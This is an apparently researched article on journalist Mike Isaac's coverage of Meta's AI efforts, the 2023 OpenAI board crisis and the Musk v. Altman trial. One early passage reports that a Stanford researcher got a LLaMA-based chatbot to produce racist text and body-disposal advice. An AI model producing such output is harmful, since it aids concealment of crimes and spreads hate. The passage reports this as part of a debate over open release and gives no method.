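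Metz and Isaac explained that Meta could stay important, even though OpenAI and Google were ahead, if programmers everywhere built on its technology. They also gave a good deal of space to people who thought the release was dangerous. Researchers at Stanford University had built a chatbot from LLaMA and put it online. One of them, Moussa Doumbouya, got it to produce racist text and explain how to dispose of a dead body without being caught. He told colleagues in a private chat, which The Times saw, that releasing it was like leaving "a grenade available to everyone in a grocery store." Stanford took the chatbot down.

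Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that a few people could already write disinformation and hate speech, and that social networks could stop it from spreading. He also asked whether people wanted a couple of powerful American companies to control every AI system. His second argument is stronger, because limiting spread works against propaganda, which needs an audience, but not against instructions that one person uses in private. The first argument also depends on Facebook catching harmful posts, and Isaac had said two years earlier that Facebook would never catch them all.

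The Stanford examples showed that the system would produce ugly text, which was already common on the internet, but not that anyone had been harmed. The leak was the more serious problem because Meta could not recall the weights, whereas Stanford could switch off its chatbot.

Two years later Meta was struggling to keep up. On June 10, 2025, Metz and Isaac reported that it was setting up a laboratory to pursue "superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms people. SiliconANGLE's *Meta reportedly forming superintelligence lab amid Llama 4 Behemoth delays* (2025) summarized their story. Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, was to lead the lab. Early reports of the price varied, but Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale, according to *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (O'Brien, 2025). That valued Scale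 at about $29 billion, roughly double its valuation in the previous funding round.

Meta was also offering some researchers pay packages as high as $100 million, according to *Meta Is Building a Superintelligence Lab. What Is That?*, an explainer that Metz wrote without Isaac. Such packages usually include shares that an employee receives over several years, so the figure is not a yearly salary. Metz explained that leading researchers were already rich and wanted ambitious projects, so Meta needed an ambitious goal as well as money. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told him that terms such as superintelligence had become "a branding thing".

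The spending did not quickly put Meta ahead. In October 2025 Isaac and his colleague Eli Tan reported in *Meta Cuts 600 Jobs at A.I. Superintelligence Labs* that the company was shrinking the new organization. In August 2026 Meta released a family of small models called Muse Glimmer and promised to publish the weights of its most advanced model, Muse Spark 1.2. However, Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

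### Safety in the coverage

Isaac's AI stories grew out of a business beat and are mainly about money, rivalry and Zuckerberg's judgment. He covered safety most fully in the 2023 article on LLaMA, where he and Metz quoted the Stanford researchers and Zoubin Ghahramani, a Google vice president. The reporters described the dangers of misuse and lost jobs but did not discuss whether people might lose control of a very capable AI system.

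Other outlets picked up details about people and money from The Times's June 2025 reporting on Meta's superintelligence laboratory. Platformer's *Meta looks for an AI reset* credited The Times and Bloomberg with revealing what Meta would get for its roughly $14 billion. *After AI setbacks, Meta bets billions on undefined "superintelligence"*, an Ars Technica article, repeated The Times's detail that Wang had once lived in the same house as Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

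This emphasis is defensible if superintelligence was mainly a label for attracting staff, as Kambhampati suggested. In that case, the investment and the pay offers were the real news, and reporters could verify them. But Meta was spending billions of dollars on the goal, whatever it meant by the word, and readers also needed to know what the company would do if it succeeded. By April 2026, Meta itself treated safety as a practical matter and wanted to make sure that open versions of Wang's first models did not create new safety risks before it released them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

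Isaac left the Meta beat soon after the laboratory stories. On July 8, 2025, Ellen Pollock, the business editor of The Times, told the staff in a memo that Tan would take over Meta and Isaac would become Silicon Valley correspondent. Roush (2025) published the memo in *NY Times taps Tan to cover Meta, Isaac to cover Silicon Valley*. Isaac was to carry out quick investigations of technology companies, write about social media and the media business, meet investors and entrepreneurs, examine technology leaders and their politics, and mentor new reporters. Pollock mentioned "the A.I. race" only among the subjects he had already covered, but reporting on Silicon Valley's investors and executives in 2025 would almost certainly have involved it.

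## OpenAI, the Musk trial and the move to The Atlantic, 2023 to 2026

Isaac was still covering Meta when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. OpenAI had started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board still controlled the company that made ChatGPT. Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They said publicly only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, its biggest investor. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who removed him had lost their seats.

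OpenAI's directors had enough votes to dismiss Sam Altman, but he returned because employees and investors wanted him back. Uber's investors, by contrast, forced Travis Kalanick out even though they could not outvote him.

### Three stories about the dismissal

The directors had explained little, so reporters had to find out why they had acted. Isaac shared the byline on three of The Times's main stories about the directors' decision. Outsiders can't tell which reporter found what, though his name came first only on the third story.

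Metz, Mickle and Isaac published *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* on November 21, 2023. They reported that Altman and the board had been bickering for more than a year and that the directors could not agree on who should fill the empty seats. Simon Willison, in a blog post under the same title, called it the first report he had seen with "a glimmer of an explanation".

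The most important new detail was a quarrel over a research paper, *Decoding Intentions*, which Toner had written with two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It examined how companies and governments can show that they mean what they say about AI. A promise is easier to believe if keeping it requires a sacrifice, and one of the paper's examples was Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, which had held back its chatbot Claude. Toner and her colleagues were more critical of ChatGPT, whose release they thought might have set off a "race to the bottom" in safety, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*.

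Altman thought the paper was dangerous for the company. According to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*, the Times had obtained an email showing that he had reprimanded Toner for it, and reported that he then tried to remove her from the board. Toner defended it as an academic paper. Al-Sibai noted in *OpenAI's Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman* that much of the rest of the Times's reporting came from unnamed insiders. Three people told the reporters, for example, that a group of researchers had earlier asked the board to remove Altman. When that failed, they left, and one of them started Anthropic in 2021.

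Later accounts support the story but suggest that the paper mattered less than what Altman did about it. Bloomberg News' *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) reports that, while negotiating his return, he offered to apologize publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about Altman, writes that he told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should obviously leave the board, though McCauley had said no such thing. If Hagey is right, the directors had caught Altman misleading them about one another, which explains the phrase "consistently candid" much better than a dispute over an academic paper.

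The second story, *Inside OpenAI's Crisis Over the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Mickle, Metz and colleagues, 2023), appeared on December 9 and reconstructed the dismissal and the days that followed. Karen Weise, who covered Microsoft for The Times, was the fourth reporter. In the Star-Advertiser's reprint, Altman joined a video call from Las Vegas expecting to speak to Sutskever and found the three outside directors there too. They had talked about him privately for months and had voted to remove him the afternoon before, on a call that took 15 minutes. Altman asked, "How can I help?" and promised to support an interim chief executive, but within hours he was fighting to return.

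Only five people were on the Las Vegas call, so the details must have come from one of them or from someone they told. All five had a reason to want their own version published. The outline is fairly reliable, because the two sides had little reason to invent the same sequence of events. But a detail such as Altman widening his eyes may rest on one person's memory.

The reporters' framing is more doubtful. They wrote that the dismissal came from years of tension between people who feared AI and people who saw a chance for profit and prestige. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI safety, had argued in November that the fight was really over control of the board. In March 2024 OpenAI published the conclusions of an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. The lawyers found that the directors had lost trust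 in Altman, but that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused their decision. They also found that his conduct did not require his removal.

The review isn't conclusive, because the board that commissioned it had replaced the one that dismissed Altman, and OpenAI released only a summary. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, also describes a board that had come to distrust him. In one incident in the excerpt, he told the directors that a safety panel had approved three changes to GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. Toner asked for proof and found the panel had approved only one.

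An incident like that involves both honesty and safety, because directors can't do their job if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them about safety checks. The December story was therefore right that safety was part of the quarrel, but it made the dismissal sound more like a clash of philosophies than the later evidence supports.

### Mira Murati's part

On March 7, 2024, the day before OpenAI announced the review's findings, Isaac, Mickle and Metz reported that Mira Murati had played a pivotal role in Altman's dismissal. Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had served as interim chief executive when Altman was dismissed and had soon joined the effort to bring him back. According to their unnamed sources, she had written Altman a private memo questioning his management and had shared her concerns with the board. Sutskever had raised similar complaints.

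Murati and Sutskever disputed the story through their lawyers. Murati's lawyer said it was "flat wrong" that she had approached the board to get Altman fired, and suggested that former directors were trying to shift the blame to her. Sutskever's lawyer said the claim that he had approached the board was "categorically false". Murati also told employees that she had never gone to the board with feedback about Altman, but had given it when individual directors asked.

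Her statement confirms much of the story. She denied that she had started the conversation or wanted Altman dismissed, but she didn't deny criticizing him to directors. Her later support for his return suggests that she didn't mean to force him out.

Sutskever's denial has held up less well. In the fall of 2023 he sent secret memos about Altman to the three outside directors. When Musk's lawyers questioned him under oath in October 2025 for the lawsuit over OpenAI, he said the directors had asked him for a written account. It ran to 52 pages and accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Most of the screenshots in it came from Murati. The directors may have asked for the account, as he said, but it was a long case against Altman, and The Times was right about the part he played. At the trial in 2026, Musk's lawyers listed Murati among the people who had not trusted Altman.

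Sutskever also admitted that he had not checked some of what Murati told him and said he had learned the importance of firsthand knowledge. If he got a complaint from Murati and passed it on to the directors, three or four sources in any of the three stories may be repeating one person's account.

### The Times's own dispute with OpenAI

On December 27, 2023, The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, accusing them of using millions of its articles without permission to train their AI systems. The companies argued that this was fair use. In 2025 a federal judge allowed the main claims to proceed. After the suit began, Times articles about OpenAI usually included a sentence disclosing it. The November and December stories came out before the suit, though The Times had been negotiating with both companies since April.

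A reporter has no part in such a suit and gains nothing directly if the paper wins, but OpenAI's supporters can reasonably ask whether the company's opponent in court will cover it fairly. Testimony and later reporting from outside The Times, though, bear out most of what Isaac and his colleagues wrote about the dismissal. Nobody mentioned the suit in his two broadcast interviews about OpenAI in May 2026, on NPR and PBS. The hosts should have disclosed it, since they were asking him to judge the company.

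Some people who worry about AI risk distrust The Times for another reason. In 2021 Metz wrote an article about Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with many of them, and the blog's author, Scott Alexander, accused Metz of smearing it by association. Isaac did not write the article.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it much of its early money, but left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, accusing them of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and Isaac covered it for The Times.

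The lawyers drew on ten years of emails. In the earliest, from 2015, Musk and Altman were friendly and even flattering to each other, and Isaac compared the correspondence to a time capsule. Around 2017 Altman and Brockman concluded that training advanced AI might cost billions of dollars instead of the tens of millions they had expected, and that a nonprofit could not raise that much. Musk's side argued that he had wanted to build AI safely without making a profit. OpenAI's lawyers answered with emails in which he discussed turning OpenAI into a company under his control. They also pointed out that he now owned a competitor, xAI.

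Musk had also suggested putting OpenAI inside Tesla, his electric car company. In PBS's *What Did We Learn from the Elon Musk-Sam Altman Trial?* (2026), Isaac mistakenly said that people had not known about this before the trial. OpenAI had published emails about the proposal in March 2024.

On May 18 the jury took only a couple of hours to reject Musk's suit, which sought $150 billion. It decided that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing (the statute of limitations). Isaac explained that Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued in 2024. That simplifies slightly, because the clock usually starts when someone learns of the wrong or should have learned of it, and leaving the board was not itself a wrong. But OpenAI had announced a profit-making arm and a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in 2019, so it was hard for Musk to argue that he could not have known in time.

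Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal. Isaac thought the phrase was too strong, since the deadline is part of the law. He agreed that the jury had not decided whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unjustly, so OpenAI won the case without proving that Musk's accusations were false. Musk also attacked the judge online as an activist, then deleted the post, and his representatives asked The Times to mention the deletion.

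### What he has said about AI companies

Isaac said more about his own views in these interviews than he usually could in a news story, but he also spent much of them explaining other people's. On NPR during the trial, he mostly summarized the two sides, according to the transcript NHPR (2026) published. He said the case came down to "which billionaire you believe is doing this the right way." His clearest judgment was about Altman's day on the witness stand, which he called "pretty devastating". Musk's lawyers had questioned Altman's honesty and his investments in companies that later did business with OpenAI. Altman answered humbly that people had misunderstood him, whereas Musk had been combative when he testified.

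After the verdict, Isaac told PBS that the trial had raised the question of who should be the "steward" of advanced AI, but he wasn't sure it had produced an answer. The jury only had to decide whether Musk had sued in time, not whether either man would be a good steward. Isaac said nearly every big technology company was now trying to build such systems, and he wondered which of their leaders had the right intentions. Intentions are hard to judge from outside, and they can change, as the emails from 2015 showed. It may be more useful to ask who could stop a bad steward. OpenAI's board failed to do that in 2023, even though it had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive.

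Isaac also thought that Musk had partly won, because the trial had dragged Altman and OpenAI "through the mud". Before it began, Musk had sent Brockman a message threatening to make him and Altman the most hated men on Earth. Isaac believed the damage was serious because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and small investors might hesitate to trust a man painted as the biggest liar in Silicon Valley. Isaac was describing the case against Altman with that phrase, and he left open whether people should believe it. His claim about the damage is plausible, but he offered no evidence that investors or customers had changed their minds.

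He was more critical of the industry's public messages. AI executives had warned for years that their technology might be dangerous, he said, and now wanted to talk about its benefits. OpenAI had bought a media company to help change how the public saw AI. He also said large software companies were cutting 10 to 20 percent of their staff because they thought AI could replace those workers. Isaac called this "a real mixed message". The warnings and the promises could both be true, since a powerful technology can help some people and harm others. But companies that change their emphasis just before selling shares invite suspicion, and Isaac was right to connect the new message to the share sales. His figures for job cuts are weaker evidence, because he named no companies, and executives cutting costs for other reasons may prefer to credit AI.

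His last point was about ordinary savers. AI companies needed so much money for computing that they were turning from venture capitalists to governments, and their investments in data centers were already supporting a large part of the American economy. Many Americans save for retirement through employer-sponsored 401(k) accounts, often in index funds. These funds buy shares in every company in an index such as the S&P 500, which is heavily weighted toward technology companies. People who never chose to invest in AI could therefore lose money if it earns less than its builders expect. Isaac said he did not want to be alarmist, but he thought savers should consider who governed these companies and whether they trusted those people's judgment.

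He did not say which company should lead, propose any regulation or discuss whether people could lose control of advanced AI.

### Leaving The Times

Pui-Wing Tam announced Isaac's departure on October 5, 2026, in a memo that Roush published. She gave no reason for it. She wrote that Isaac posted scraps of news for colleagues, helped them finish their stories and nagged his editors to move faster. She called his haranguing sometimes annoying but said he was "rarely wrong". She also confirmed that The Times's reporting on Uber's workplace troubles had won the Loeb Award.

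Four days later The Atlantic announced that he would join as a staff writer in December and stay in the Bay Area. Its editor in chief, Jeffrey Goldberg, and executive editor, Adrienne LaFrance, wrote that they were working "to expand our presence in Silicon Valley", according to Editor and Publisher. The magazine had also just hired Kevin Roose, known for his technology column in The Times, as a contributing writer. Goldberg and LaFrance praised Isaac's work on Meta and Uber. No announced beat or first article for the magazine has been found.

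Isaac left a newspaper that is suing OpenAI for a magazine that agreed in 2024 to license its articles to the company. If he writes about OpenAI for The Atlantic, his readers will need to know about that agreement, just as Times readers needed to know about the lawsuit.
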